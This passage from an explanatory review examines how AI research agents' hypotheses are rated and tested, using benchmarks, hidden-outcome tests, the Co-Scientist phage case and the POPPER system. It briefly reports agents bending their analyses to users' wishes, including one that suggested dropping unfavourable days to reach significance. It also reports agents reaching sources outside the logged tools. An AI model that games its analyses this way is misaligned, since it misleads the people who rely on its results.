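| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The agent's ideas began ahead of the human ideas on all four scores, but all four then fell significantly further than the human scores, and the agent's ideas finished behind. None of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point. When each of the 181 reviews counted separately, the human ideas were significantly ahead on every score except novelty, but that analysis treats the four or five reviews of each project as if they were about different ideas. The study therefore shows that the agent's early lead disappeared, but not that the human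 ideas were better.

Within each group, the early ratings were poor predictors of which ideas would do well. The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for the agent's ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement about the agent's ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to do slightly worse. With so few projects, a correlation would need to exceed roughly 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, and disagreement among reviewers makes any real relationship harder to detect. A modest link between ratings and results is therefore still possible, but a strong one is unlikely given these figures, at least for the agent's ideas.

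The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores fell. Before the work began, many reviewers assumed the method would succeed and rated the paper that would result. Afterwards they could see small improvements, high computing costs and missing comparisons with standard methods. Some proposals had also promised more than could be done in three months. In six of the agent's ideas, the researchers replaced planned ratings by people, such as native speakers of several languages, with automated scoring. Si and colleagues got the same overall result when they repeated the analysis without these six.

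All of the ideas were about prompting language models, and a newer agent might propose more practical ones. The final measure was still a reviewer's score, although reviewers took measured results into account. Pharmacologists may also be better at predicting whether a drug will work than computer scientists are at predicting whether a prompt will. But the study is a good reason to ask for evidence that they are before using ratings to choose the 40 pairs.

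More recently, *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six current models write over 90,000 proposals using literature available up to 2025, and compared them with papers from 2026. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the papers, with the widest gap in expected success. Proposals that matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed. The papers were a harder standard than the untested human ideas that Si and colleagues used, because they reported research that had already succeeded well enough to be written up.

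### Spotting weak proposals

Even if a judge cannot predict which pairs will work, it could save tests by removing proposals whose experiments would not settle the question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on machine-learning proposals in *SoundnessBench*. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the plan for testing it. Conference reviewers had given 458 of these papers low marks for soundness and 641 high marks. Ho, Liu and colleagues then asked twelve models to identify which proposals had received low marks and which had received high marks.

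On average, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. A stricter prompt, with instructions to reject anything not clearly strong, cut approval of weak proposals to 19.9% but also cut approval of sound ones to 36.2%. GPT-5.4 was the best judge under the ordinary prompt, rejecting 64.6% of weak proposals and approving 74.6% of sound ones. Under the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal, including the sound ones.

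The conference reviewers had seen the full papers, so some may have marked a paper down for a fault that did not appear in the proposal. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak.

The better prompt for a laboratory depends on how many tests it can run. Suppose half of the 400 drug-disease pairs came with a flawed plan, and a judge performed at the average of the 12 models. With the ordinary prompt, it would pass about 332 pairs, 55% of them sound, compared with 50% if there were no filter. With the strict prompt, it would pass about 112, 65% of them sound. The strict prompt would lead it to reject 128 sound pairs, but a laboratory with room for 40 tests could not have run most of those. The loss would matter more if the judge tended to reject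 the most original pairs, and these figures do not rule that out.

Choosing between proposals that are all reasonably good is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on AI safety research proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, agreed with 60% of them.

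The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so even 60% is close to what guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general agent benchmarks.

These results seem to conflict with GPT-6 Astra's good performance in *InsightPro*. This may be because *InsightPro* mixed ideas from six systems, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising which systems wrote poor proposals. A judge couldn't do this in TASTE, where a single model wrote everything. An agent's 400 drug-disease pairs also come from one source, so TASTE is probably the closer comparison, even though its subject is further from medicine.

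### Measuring the variety of a set

Evaluators rate each hypothesis separately, but the laboratory is choosing a set. If 30 of the 40 pairs depend on the same enzyme and the enzyme turns out not to drive scarring, those 30 will probably all fail. To measure variety, an evaluator uses a neural network to turn each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the texts have little in common. The average similarity over all pairings of hypotheses is a rough measure of how repetitive the set is.

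The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of different hypotheses. The evaluator arranges them in a table with one row and one column per hypothesis, divides every entry by the number of hypotheses, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ, which show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is

exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

A set of ten identical hypotheses scores 1, and a set of ten completely unrelated ones scores 10. Two hypotheses with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5 (the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15), so the second adds roughly half a new idea.

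Bisht and colleagues used both measures to find out whether asking several models produces more variety than asking one. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 50 materials-science papers and 52 biology papers, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Every model answered ten times per paper. For materials science, the average similarity was 0.72 between repeated answers from one model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. For biology, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

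Ten materials-science hypotheses from one model were equivalent to 2.9 distinct ones, as measured by the Vendi score. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. In biology, the same change raised it from 2.6 to 3.1. An evaluator who runs the drug search through a second company's model should therefore not expect many new candidates.

The experiment compared models only with one another, and ten scientists asked to extend the same paper might also propose similar hypotheses. Bao and colleagues included people in their comparison. They found that older models without step-by-step reasoning produced similar hypotheses, while reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as those of human authors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other, but together they suggest that models may be repetitive, though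 not much more so than people.

Embeddings can also miss important differences. "This drug slows scarring" and "this drug worsens scarring" may have similar embeddings because they share nearly all their words, although they predict opposite results. It would also help to count how many separate proteins or biological mechanisms the 400 pairs rely on. Variety doesn't indicate quality, though, since pairing drugs and diseases at random would produce varied hypotheses.

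Agents may leave out some kinds of hypothesis altogether. Bao and colleagues found that every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than scientists did. Scientists proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and in 90.6% of those cases none of the models did. An agent is therefore unlikely to suggest that a widely used drug does nothing for a disease, though that could be a valuable finding. Raters can assess only the hypotheses an agent writes, so someone has to ask it for the missing kinds.

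### Using and calibrating ratings

Ratings are most useful for finding faults that can be detected without an experiment. A specialist can reject a pair because the drug would be toxic at the dose it needs, or because a trial has already failed. Software can find duplicates. In the study by Si and colleagues, one of the agent's ideas relied on a dataset that did not exist, which a quick search would have revealed. Checking a fact is easier than predicting the result of an experiment, and judges do better with narrow questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a research plan met its stated requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether it was clear how to carry it out.

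The same study shows the risk of relying on one judge. When judging which plan was better, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the majority of three experts only half the time, while a vote of three models agreed 69% of the time. The voting models should come from different companies, and none should rate its own work. *IdeaScientist* measured how far each judge favoured systems built on its own family of models, and found less of this bias in a small Qwen model than in a leading Claude model. Evaluators also have to watch for missing scores. *HypoKG* dropped Claude Sonnet as a judge because the model's content filter refused 14% of the hypotheses about the biochemistry of disease.

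An evaluator can test any judge, human or machine, by including proposals whose quality is already known. For the drug search, these might include pairs that failed in earlier trials, recently confirmed pairs that the judge could not have read about, and plans with a deliberate error. The judge's error rate on these proposals shows how far to trust its other ratings. Some proposals should appear twice, since people's standards change. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas in two rounds and included the same human-written idea in both, so that a change in its score would show that the raters had changed.

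Discussion can make expert ratings more consistent. In *TASTE*, agreement between researchers rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards, counting only judgements in which they were confident. Some of the disagreement came from researchers misreading a proposal. The evaluator should keep the scores from before the discussion as well, because a persuasive colleague can make a group agree on the wrong answer.

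It also helps to ask for a probability instead of a score out of ten, because the laboratory can check a probability, but not a score, against its test results. If a specialist gives 50 pairs a 20% chance of passing, about ten should pass. The laboratory can only check this if it tests some pairs with low ratings too, and it can then use the results to correct the ratings of the pairs it leaves untested.

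## Scoring predictions against laboratory results the agent has not seen

An evaluator who can't wait for new experiments can use finished ones. In a hidden-outcome test, the agent predicts results that a laboratory has already measured but the evaluator withholds. The evaluator scores the predictions against those measurements, so the score doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Computational biologists have tested their own methods this way for decades. In the CASP challenge, for instance, organisers withhold newly measured protein structures while research groups submit predictions.

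### How the test works

Suppose a partner laboratory has tested 30 drugs on scarred human liver cells and has not published the results. The evaluator first chooses which experiments to use. The records must be complete, including drugs that had no effect, and the differences between drugs must be larger than the measurement error. A series in which one drug's effect simply rises with the dose is a poor choice because anyone could rank the results by extending the trend.

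Next, the evaluator writes down what the agent will receive and what it must return. The agent receives the drug names, the doses, the procedure and a definition of the measurement, and returns the drugs ranked from weakest to strongest effect. Software can grade this ranking without the judge that a written explanation would need. The evaluator should also set rules in advance for scoring missing or badly formatted answers.

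The evaluator has to prevent leakage, which is access to the answer through training data, search or the wording of the task. The evaluator lists the experiments in random order, with neutral labels and descriptions in the same style, and keeps the measurements on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. After the agent submits its ordering, a program on that computer compares it with the measurements.

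### Rank correlation and chance

The usual score for an ordering is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If there are n candidates and no ties, and d is the difference between a candidate's predicted and measured rank, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A perfect ordering scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random orderings average 0. Here is an example with five drugs, ranked from the weakest effect to the strongest.

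| Drug | Measured fall in collagen | Measured rank | Predicted rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 12% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 31% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 40% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. There are 120 ways to order five drugs, and eight of them score 0.8 or more, so a random guess would still do this well about 7% of the time.

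To guard against such luck, the evaluator sets a chance threshold by scoring thousands of random orderings and finding the value that 95% of them do not exceed. For five drugs the threshold is 0.8, so an agent has to score 0.9 or 1 to exceed it. Longer lists have lower thresholds, because a random ordering of many candidates rarely comes close to the right one.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the effects. If the five drugs had reduced collagen by only 1% to 5%, in the same order, the score would be the same, though none of them would be worth pursuing. Rank correlation also gives no extra weight to the top of the list. The agent in the example put D first, so a laboratory with room for one test would have missed the best drug. It is therefore worth reporting how often the agent's first choice performed best in the laboratory.

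### Science Prediction Universe

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, gave this kind of test to agents with web access, scientific software and a graphics processor. An agent had up to eight hours per task to rank a set of experiments by a measured outcome, such as reaction yield or material strength. The team built 100 public tasks from 85 papers published in Nature Portfolio journals between January 2025 and August 2026, and experts designed 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments by partner laboratories. The tasks cover chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and half of them contain 16 experiments or fewer.

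The researchers tested 13 configurations, each combining a model, the agent software around it and a reasoning effort setting. They used 12 models, running GPT-6 Astra at both medium and maximum effort. Some configurations did not complete every task, so the researchers calculated a task-adjusted mean, which estimates what each configuration would have averaged over all 100 public tasks.

| Result on the public tasks | Random ordering | Range across configurations |
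|---|---|---|
| Task-adjusted mean correlation | 0 | 0.227 to 0.478 |
| Share of tasks above the chance threshold | 5% | 34% to 52% |
| Pairs of experiments in the right order | 50% | 59% to 70% |
| First choice had the highest measured value | 16% | 25% to 45% |

All the agents therefore did better than chance, but even the best configuration, with Claude Opus 5.5, put about three in ten pairs in the wrong order. Six configurations, which used Claude models or GPT-6 Astra, scored between 0.393 and 0.478, and the other seven scored between 0.227 and 0.315. The order within each group is unreliable because each configuration tried each task only once. In simulated reruns with realistic variation between attempts, all 13 configurations finished in the same order only 0.1% of the time.

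More computation did not measurably improve scores. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long as at medium effort and cost about $66 per task instead of $10, but its average score was 0.022 lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about 0.03. The agent spent most of the extra time revising a ranking that was already as accurate as its final one.

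Choosing the right quantity to calculate did seem to matter. In one task, 13 agents ranked eight light-emitting compounds by how efficiently they fluoresce, and all of them ran quantum-chemistry calculations for hours. The five that based their ranking on the processes that drain energy before the molecule can emit light scored between 0.55 and 0.88, while the four that relied mainly on how strongly the molecule emits scored between −0.50 and 0.17. A long and technically correct calculation is therefore weak evidence for a prediction unless someone has checked that the calculated quantity controls the measured one.

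The agents also shared many of their mistakes. The average correlation between two configurations' rankings was 0.52, compared with 0.33 between their rankings and the measurements. On one cancer task, the rankings from 11 configurations correlated at 0.90 with one another but averaged only 0.27 with the measurements. One cause was that the agents often assumed that results rise or fall steadily with temperature, concentration or composition. Almost a quarter of their rankings followed one of these variables nearly perfectly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. This assumption would probably cause fewer errors in everyday laboratory work, because the task designers had avoided series with a simple trend.

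Agents tended to score better on the tasks where they agreed more, so agreement was some evidence of accuracy. Averaging all their rankings also raised the score by 0.081 over the typical submission. But averaging cancels only the errors that differ between agents, so shared errors remain.

The agents' own confidence was even less useful. In 63 reports, an agent stated the correlation it expected to achieve. The median expectation was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49. Agents that expected higher scores did hardly any better than the rest.

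### Task selection, refusals and rules

A different selection of tasks could have produced higher or lower scores, so 0.478 is not an estimate of how well agents predict experiments in general. The researchers ran trial evaluations on a larger pool, chose one task for each of 29 subfields, and picked the other 71 partly for "informative difficulty", which they judged mainly by how GPT-6 Astra had done. Relying on that model's results may have put it at a disadvantage.

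No model's scores influenced the choice of private experiments. On the tasks drawn from these experiments, the 11 configurations with at least nine scored attempts averaged between 0.206 and 0.405. Of all 13 configurations, 12 did significantly better than random. The gap between the two groups of models did not reappear, but 16 tasks from four series of experiments are too few to rule it out.

Scores on the private tasks also depended heavily on what the laboratory measured. All 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking a set of battery electrolytes by how well they conduct ions. Their scores fell to between −0.55 and 0.07 when they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages each can withstand. Similarly, an agent that can predict whether a drug binds its target may be unable to predict whether the drug reduces scarring.

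Safety refusals also complicate the comparison. A filter for biological risk stopped Claude Opus 5.5 on 56 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69, including every medicine task. The main results exclude these attempts, so Opus 5.5's first place is based on 44 tasks, mostly in materials science. The refused tasks were about as hard as the rest for the other models, which suggests that the filter did not leave Opus 5.5 with an easy set, but its performance on the medical tasks is unknown. Under the grader's original rule, which scores a refusal as −1, the two models drop from near the top to the bottom. That ranking may be more relevant to a laboratory looking for drugs, since a model that refuses medical questions cannot help it.

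Formatting had a similar effect. Doubao, a ByteDance model, averaged −0.126 under the original rule because the grader rejected 33 of its files for mislabelled fields. After a program recovered Doubao's orderings, the model's average rose to 0.315.

Tu and colleagues banned the use of results from the original study and from experiments of the same type, which may make the agents look worse than they would be in practice. A chemist predicting a reaction's yield would normally start with the yields of similar reactions. The ban makes the test a cleaner measure of reasoning but a less realistic measure of the agent's usefulness. The benchmark also compares agents only with random orderings and with one another, so it doesn't show whether a specialist would have done better.

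### Tests with a single answer

In most earlier hidden-outcome tests, a model answered one question at a time without tools. Luo and colleagues (2024) built BrainBench, in which a model has to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a version with altered results. They reported that language models did better than human experts. SciPredict has 405 questions about the outcomes of physics, chemistry and biology experiments, which models answer with search turned off. In AssayBench, a model ranks genes by their effect in CRISPR screens, experiments in which researchers disable or alter many genes to see how cells respond. The AssayBench evaluation included some agents as well as models answering directly.

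BrainBench gives the model two options, one of them correct, so a guess is right half the time and the model never has to think of a result itself. Ranking genes is closer to choosing 40 pairs from 400, because both involve deciding which candidates from a long list are worth testing.

Tu and colleagues object that a single answer without tools measures what a model already knows rather than what it can find out. That is true, but their own results make the difference look smaller than expected. Agents that fetched papers or ran simulations scored no better on the same tasks than agents that did not. They did not test the same models without any tools, so their results can't show how much the tools contributed. A quick single-answer test may still be a reasonable way to screen models before a longer evaluation.

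### Revealing a study in stages

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) tries to separate having an idea from working out its consequences. Four models predicted the findings of 45 recent materials papers three times, with more information each time. They first saw only the topic and research question, then also the null hypothesis of no effect, and finally the experimental procedure as well. A model that does well at the first stage has come up with the finding from very little information, while success only at the last stage suggests that it can reason about an experiment someone else designed.

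The models wrote their predictions in prose, which is harder to grade than a ranking. GPT-5 split each paper's findings and each prediction into separate claims, matched them, and scored how well they agreed. The resulting F1 score is close to 1 when a prediction covers most of the paper's claims and contradicts few of them. Given only the question, GPT-5.4 scored about 0.70. For a paper on plastic reinforced with plant fibres, it predicted the main relationships correctly but also named a best treatment level, which the paper had not reported.

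Adding the null hypothesis improved scores more than adding the procedure did, perhaps because a model could do fairly well by predicting the opposite of the null hypothesis it was given. GPT-5 had extracted the question, the null hypothesis and the results from the finished paper, in a process designed so that the results would reject the null hypothesis. The research question may also have contained hints, since GPT-5 wrote it with the paper's hypothesis in view.

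Lew and colleagues tested their grading method on claims drawn from increasingly large portions of each paper, and the scores rose as expected. This does not show how an uninformed guess would score. Because papers usually report that a treatment worked, "the treated material is stronger" might get a respectable F1 without any insight. A useful comparison would be a model that always predicts the expected improvement, or one that receives the question without its key details.

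### Keeping the answer from leaking

Evaluators have three main defences against leakage, and each misses something.

| Defence | What it keeps out | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Date cut-off | Papers published after the model's training data ends | Preprints, talks and earlier papers from the same group |
| Anonymised tasks | Clues from names, labels and the order of the list | A study that the model recognises from its details |
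| Unpublished data | The measured results themselves | Earlier work that nearly implies the answer, and hints in the question |

The easiest way to ensure that an agent has not seen the results is to use only those published after its model's training data ends. *ProjectionBench* draws on articles from the previous six months, and its developers can replace them as new models appear. This method works only if the model is offline, so it cannot test an agent as a laboratory would use it. Developers also need to know exactly when the training data ends, and a later update to the model can invalidate the test even if the questions stay the same.

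Science Prediction Universe let agents search the web, so it used four safeguards. The grader was isolated and the tasks were anonymous. Agents had to use search tools that recorded every request, and had to stop if they came across a forbidden result. Software scanned what the tools returned for the title or identifying number of the original study. The private tasks provided a check that did not depend on these safeguards.

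One safeguard would not have been enough. In 42% of the scored attempts on public tasks, the agent disclosed in its report that it remembered some relevant results, and in 42 attempts it identified the original study. Almost a quarter of attempts sent at least one request outside the recorded tools, usually to download software. The scan for titles flagged 110 of the 1,300 attempts. After adjusting for task difficulty, these scored 0.053 higher than other attempts by the same configurations, a difference that could be due to chance. Leakage therefore probably did not produce the overall result, although the scan would miss an agent that found the numbers in a review article or remembered them without saying so.

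Unpublished measurements are the strongest defence against the agent having already seen the results, but they are scarce, and outsiders cannot inspect a test that has to stay secret. The agent may also be able to infer an unpublished result from earlier papers. That is legitimate scientific reasoning, but the prediction may require less reasoning than "unpublished" implies.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

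The best-known case of an agent matching an unpublished result concerns phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, or capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that injects the DNA into a cell. Capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs) are pieces of DNA that produce their own capsids but no tails, so they cannot infect a cell unaided. Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports that they occur in more than 200 bacterial species and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance.

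José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial wanted to know how cf-PICIs reached so many species. Their experiments showed that the capsids can attach to tails from a variety of phages, which lets them enter a wider range of bacteria. Google then offered to let the team try Co-Scientist. Levey reports in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that the team chose a question it had already answered because new hypotheses could take years to test.

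Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received only the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references. The team held back the results because of a pending patent. Levey gives a longer list of sources, including web search, databases and private documents that people submitted by hand. The two accounts may be compatible, since the private documents could have been the introduction and references. Two days later, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails to expand their host range, as the team had found.

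Much of this idea was already public. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Penadés's own group, had reported that cf-PICIs make their own capsids and take only the tails from phages. *PICI thieves* (Schmidt, Faith and Secor, 2023), a commentary published the same day, also described the theft of tails. The unpublished part was that the tails could come from phages other than the usual helper, including those of other species, and that this explained the spread of cf-PICIs.

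That was still a real step, but a fairly short one for a system that had been told to explain how cf-PICIs spread between species. The laboratory paper, *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He et al., 2025), presents the same idea as a hypothesis that followed from the group's earlier work. Costa said the team took several years to reach the finding, but those years included the experiments that confirmed it, while Co-Scientist's two days covered only proposing the hypothesis.

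Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She was more concerned that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" with few technical details, and that other scientists could not easily repeat such a resource-intensive test without Google's help.

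The researchers' own statements are consistent with her first point. Costa told Levey that the findings show AI's potential to "synthesise all the available evidence", a more modest claim than discovery from nothing. The companion paper, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025), assessed all five top hypotheses, not only the one that matched, and reported that some had opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. It also compared Co-Scientist with other language models. Asking microbiologists who had read the 2023 papers but did not know the answer would help show how hard the inference was. Gottweis and colleagues later wrote that the agent's design does not depend on a particular model, so another group could in principle build its own version to repeat the work.

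Some later descriptions misstate or obscure the order of events. A figure caption in the 2026 paper by Gottweis and colleagues states that laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all the agent's hypotheses, including this one, although the cf-PICI experiments came first. A review, *Unifying AI-assisted scientific discovery around exploration, hypothesis generation, and testing*, cites the case as an example of an AI system producing "experimentally verified discoveries". The order matters because the researchers chose the question knowing that it had a clear and interesting answer, while a laboratory testing an agent's new hypothesis can't know that in advance.

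The match is therefore good evidence that Co-Scientist could infer one correct mechanism from partial information and rank it first. To measure how often it can do this, evaluators would need many withheld findings, chosen before anyone had seen the agent's answers, and a written rule for what counts as a match.

### Predicting is not proposing

In the phage case, people chose the question and the agent supplied the hypothesis, but in Science Prediction Universe people also supplied the candidates for the agent to rank. Each list contained experiments that scientists had considered worth running and that had produced results worth publishing or measuring carefully. An agent could rank these lists well and still be poor at deciding what to study or at thinking of a treatment that belongs on one.

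Even so, modest skill at ranking could be valuable to the laboratory with 400 drug-disease pairs and room for 40 tests. Suppose an agent's ranking had a correlation of 0.4 with the true size of the effects, which is about the median score in Science Prediction Universe. Suppose also that the 20 pairs that would pass are those with the largest effects. If the predictions and effects both follow a bell curve, the agent's top 40 would contain about six of the 20, compared with two in a random draw. The hit rate would rise from 5% to about 16%.

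That estimate assumes that the agent ranks its own proposals as well as it ranks experiments that scientists have chosen, but it may rank them less well. The agent proposes a pair because it predicts that the drug will work. If it is wrong about how an enzyme affects scarring, the same mistake will lead it both to propose drugs that block the enzyme and to rank them highly. The evaluator can check for this by asking a partner laboratory for unpublished results on some of the agent's own pairs, but nobody will have tested most of them.

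## Testing hypotheses on data that already exist

Data collected for other reasons already contain information about many of the drugs in the agent's 400 pairs. Hospitals have records of patients who took them, and public databases hold gene measurements from healthy and diseased tissue. An agent can search such data within hours, but it can do so in so many ways that it will find support for almost any hypothesis. An evaluator therefore needs to know how many analyses the agent tried as well as what it found.

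### From a hypothesis to a prediction

To test a hypothesis such as "this drug slows liver scarring by blocking an enzyme" on existing data, someone has to work out what particular records should contain if it is true, and which result would count against it. This step is necessary because no database has an entry for the hypothesis itself.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it | How it could hold even if the hypothesis is false |
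|---|---|---|
| Patients who took the drug for another illness had less scarring than similar patients on a different drug | Equal or worse scarring | Doctors avoided giving the drug to patients with weak livers |
| People born with a less active form of the enzyme have less scarring | No difference | The same gene variant also changes a neighbouring gene |
| The enzyme is more active in scarred liver than in healthy liver | Equal or lower activity | Scarring activates the enzyme, and the enzyme does nothing to cause scarring |

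A prediction is a strong test if it would probably fail when the hypothesis is false. The last prediction in the table is a weak test because many enzymes become more active in damaged tissue. A failed prediction does not always rule out the hypothesis. For example, the patients may have taken too low a dose to affect the liver. But the evaluator should decide which explanations are acceptable before seeing the result, because otherwise any failure could be explained away.

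### Why many analyses produce false support

Statisticians usually summarise such a test with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, so a test of a non-existent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false positive in 20 independent tests is

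1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

or 64%. An agent that ran 20 tests on a useless drug and reported only the best one would therefore appear to have found something in about two cases out of three.

Even one prediction can be tested in many ways. Three definitions of scarring, four age ranges, two comparison drugs and three ways to adjust for patients' other illnesses give 72 possible analyses, and a specialist could defend each of them. Because the analyses share the same patients, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than for 72 independent tests, but it is still well above 5%.

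Agents make different choices when they analyze the same data. For each of three datasets in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents with different models and instructions tested the same hypothesis, and separate runs often reached opposite verdicts. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for one investment fund and six hypotheses about how well the market worked. The agents disagreed about as much as teams of human researchers had in an earlier study. For some hypotheses, a single choice of method explained nearly all the disagreement, so an evaluator can learn a lot by finding that choice and comparing the results under each option.

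The differences are more worrying when they follow what someone wants to find. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs before they analysed the same data, and the agents reported different, often opposite, conclusions. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps experimenters compare two versions of a product on different users. Some experimenters asked the agent to find any seven-day period with a significant result, and in a number of sessions it suggested dropping data from unfavourable days. The developers now check finished sessions for such requests.

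Preregistering an analysis offers less protection when the data already exist than in a new experiment. As *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out, a researcher can run a model, look at the result and revise the analysis as often as they like. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes correcting the p-value instead. A coding agent leaves code that anyone can rerun, so a statistician can estimate how often the agent would choose the same analysis when that analysis happens to look favourable, and adjust the p-value accordingly.

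### How POPPER combines tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that limits false positives while letting an agent choose its own tests and decide when to stop. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them. One example hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to each other.

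A design agent first reads descriptions of the available datasets, without access to the full data. It then proposes a sub-hypothesis, for example that ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in the interleukin-2 pathway, and the matching null hypothesis that there is no such link. A second model, the relevance checker, scores how much the test would reveal about the main hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low scores. An execution agent then writes and runs the analysis code and returns a p-value.

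POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. An e-value is never negative, and if the null hypothesis is true its average is at most 1. The paper's formula is e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5 it becomes

e = 0.5/√p

If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the e-value, 0.5/√p, averages exactly 1. The e-value falls as p rises and equals 1 at p = 0.25.

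POPPER updates the product of the e-values after each test. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the researcher will tolerate, and otherwise stops after a fixed number of tests. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. Here is an example with four tests of one drug-disease pair.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.0 |
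| 2 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 31.3 |

After three tests the product is about 14, so the agent has to continue. The fourth test raises it to about 31, so the agent can stop and accept the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues set α at 10% in their own experiments, which lowers the threshold to 10. With that setting, the agent would have stopped after the second test.

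The threshold works for the same reason that a gambler can't expect to profit from fair bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar, bets against the null hypothesis, and multiplies the money by the e-value after every test. If the null hypothesis is true, the money does not grow on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. Ordinary p-values don't offer this protection, because an agent that keeps testing until one falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed even if the null hypothesis is true. The drawback of this flexibility is that each test must meet a stricter standard, and a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 by itself.

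The paper does not give the κ used in the ZAP70 run, but the figures fit 0.5. The first test had a p-value of 1, giving a product of 0.5, and the second had a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which should have raised the product to about 61, but the paper gives 30.78. The formula yields that figure if the failed third test counted as a p-value of 1 and halved the product. ZAP70 passes the threshold of 10 with either figure.

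### What the error guarantee assumes

The guarantee depends on the p-values being valid, which requires the agent to choose a suitable test and run it correctly. *Fisher-R1* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values in a dataset but still fitted a straight line. The fit was highly significant because of those values, but a rank-based test found no significant relationship.

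Huang and colleagues make three further assumptions. First, if the main null hypothesis is true, every sub-hypothesis the agent tests must also be null. Otherwise the agent could collect evidence for something true but irrelevant. Second, the decision to stop may depend only on data the agent has already used. Third, the agent must choose each test without having seen the data for it, during the run or in the model's training.

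The last assumption is hard to meet with public data. Models are trained on many papers based on the gene databases that POPPER searches, so a model may have already learned where the strong associations are. Reusing data is also a problem. In one published run, on the gene GRAP2, the first two completed tests used the same table to compare GRAP2 and interleukin-2 levels across tissues. The second p-value was largely a recalculation from the same evidence, but POPPER multiplied the two e-values as if the second had come from new data.

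### How well POPPER performed

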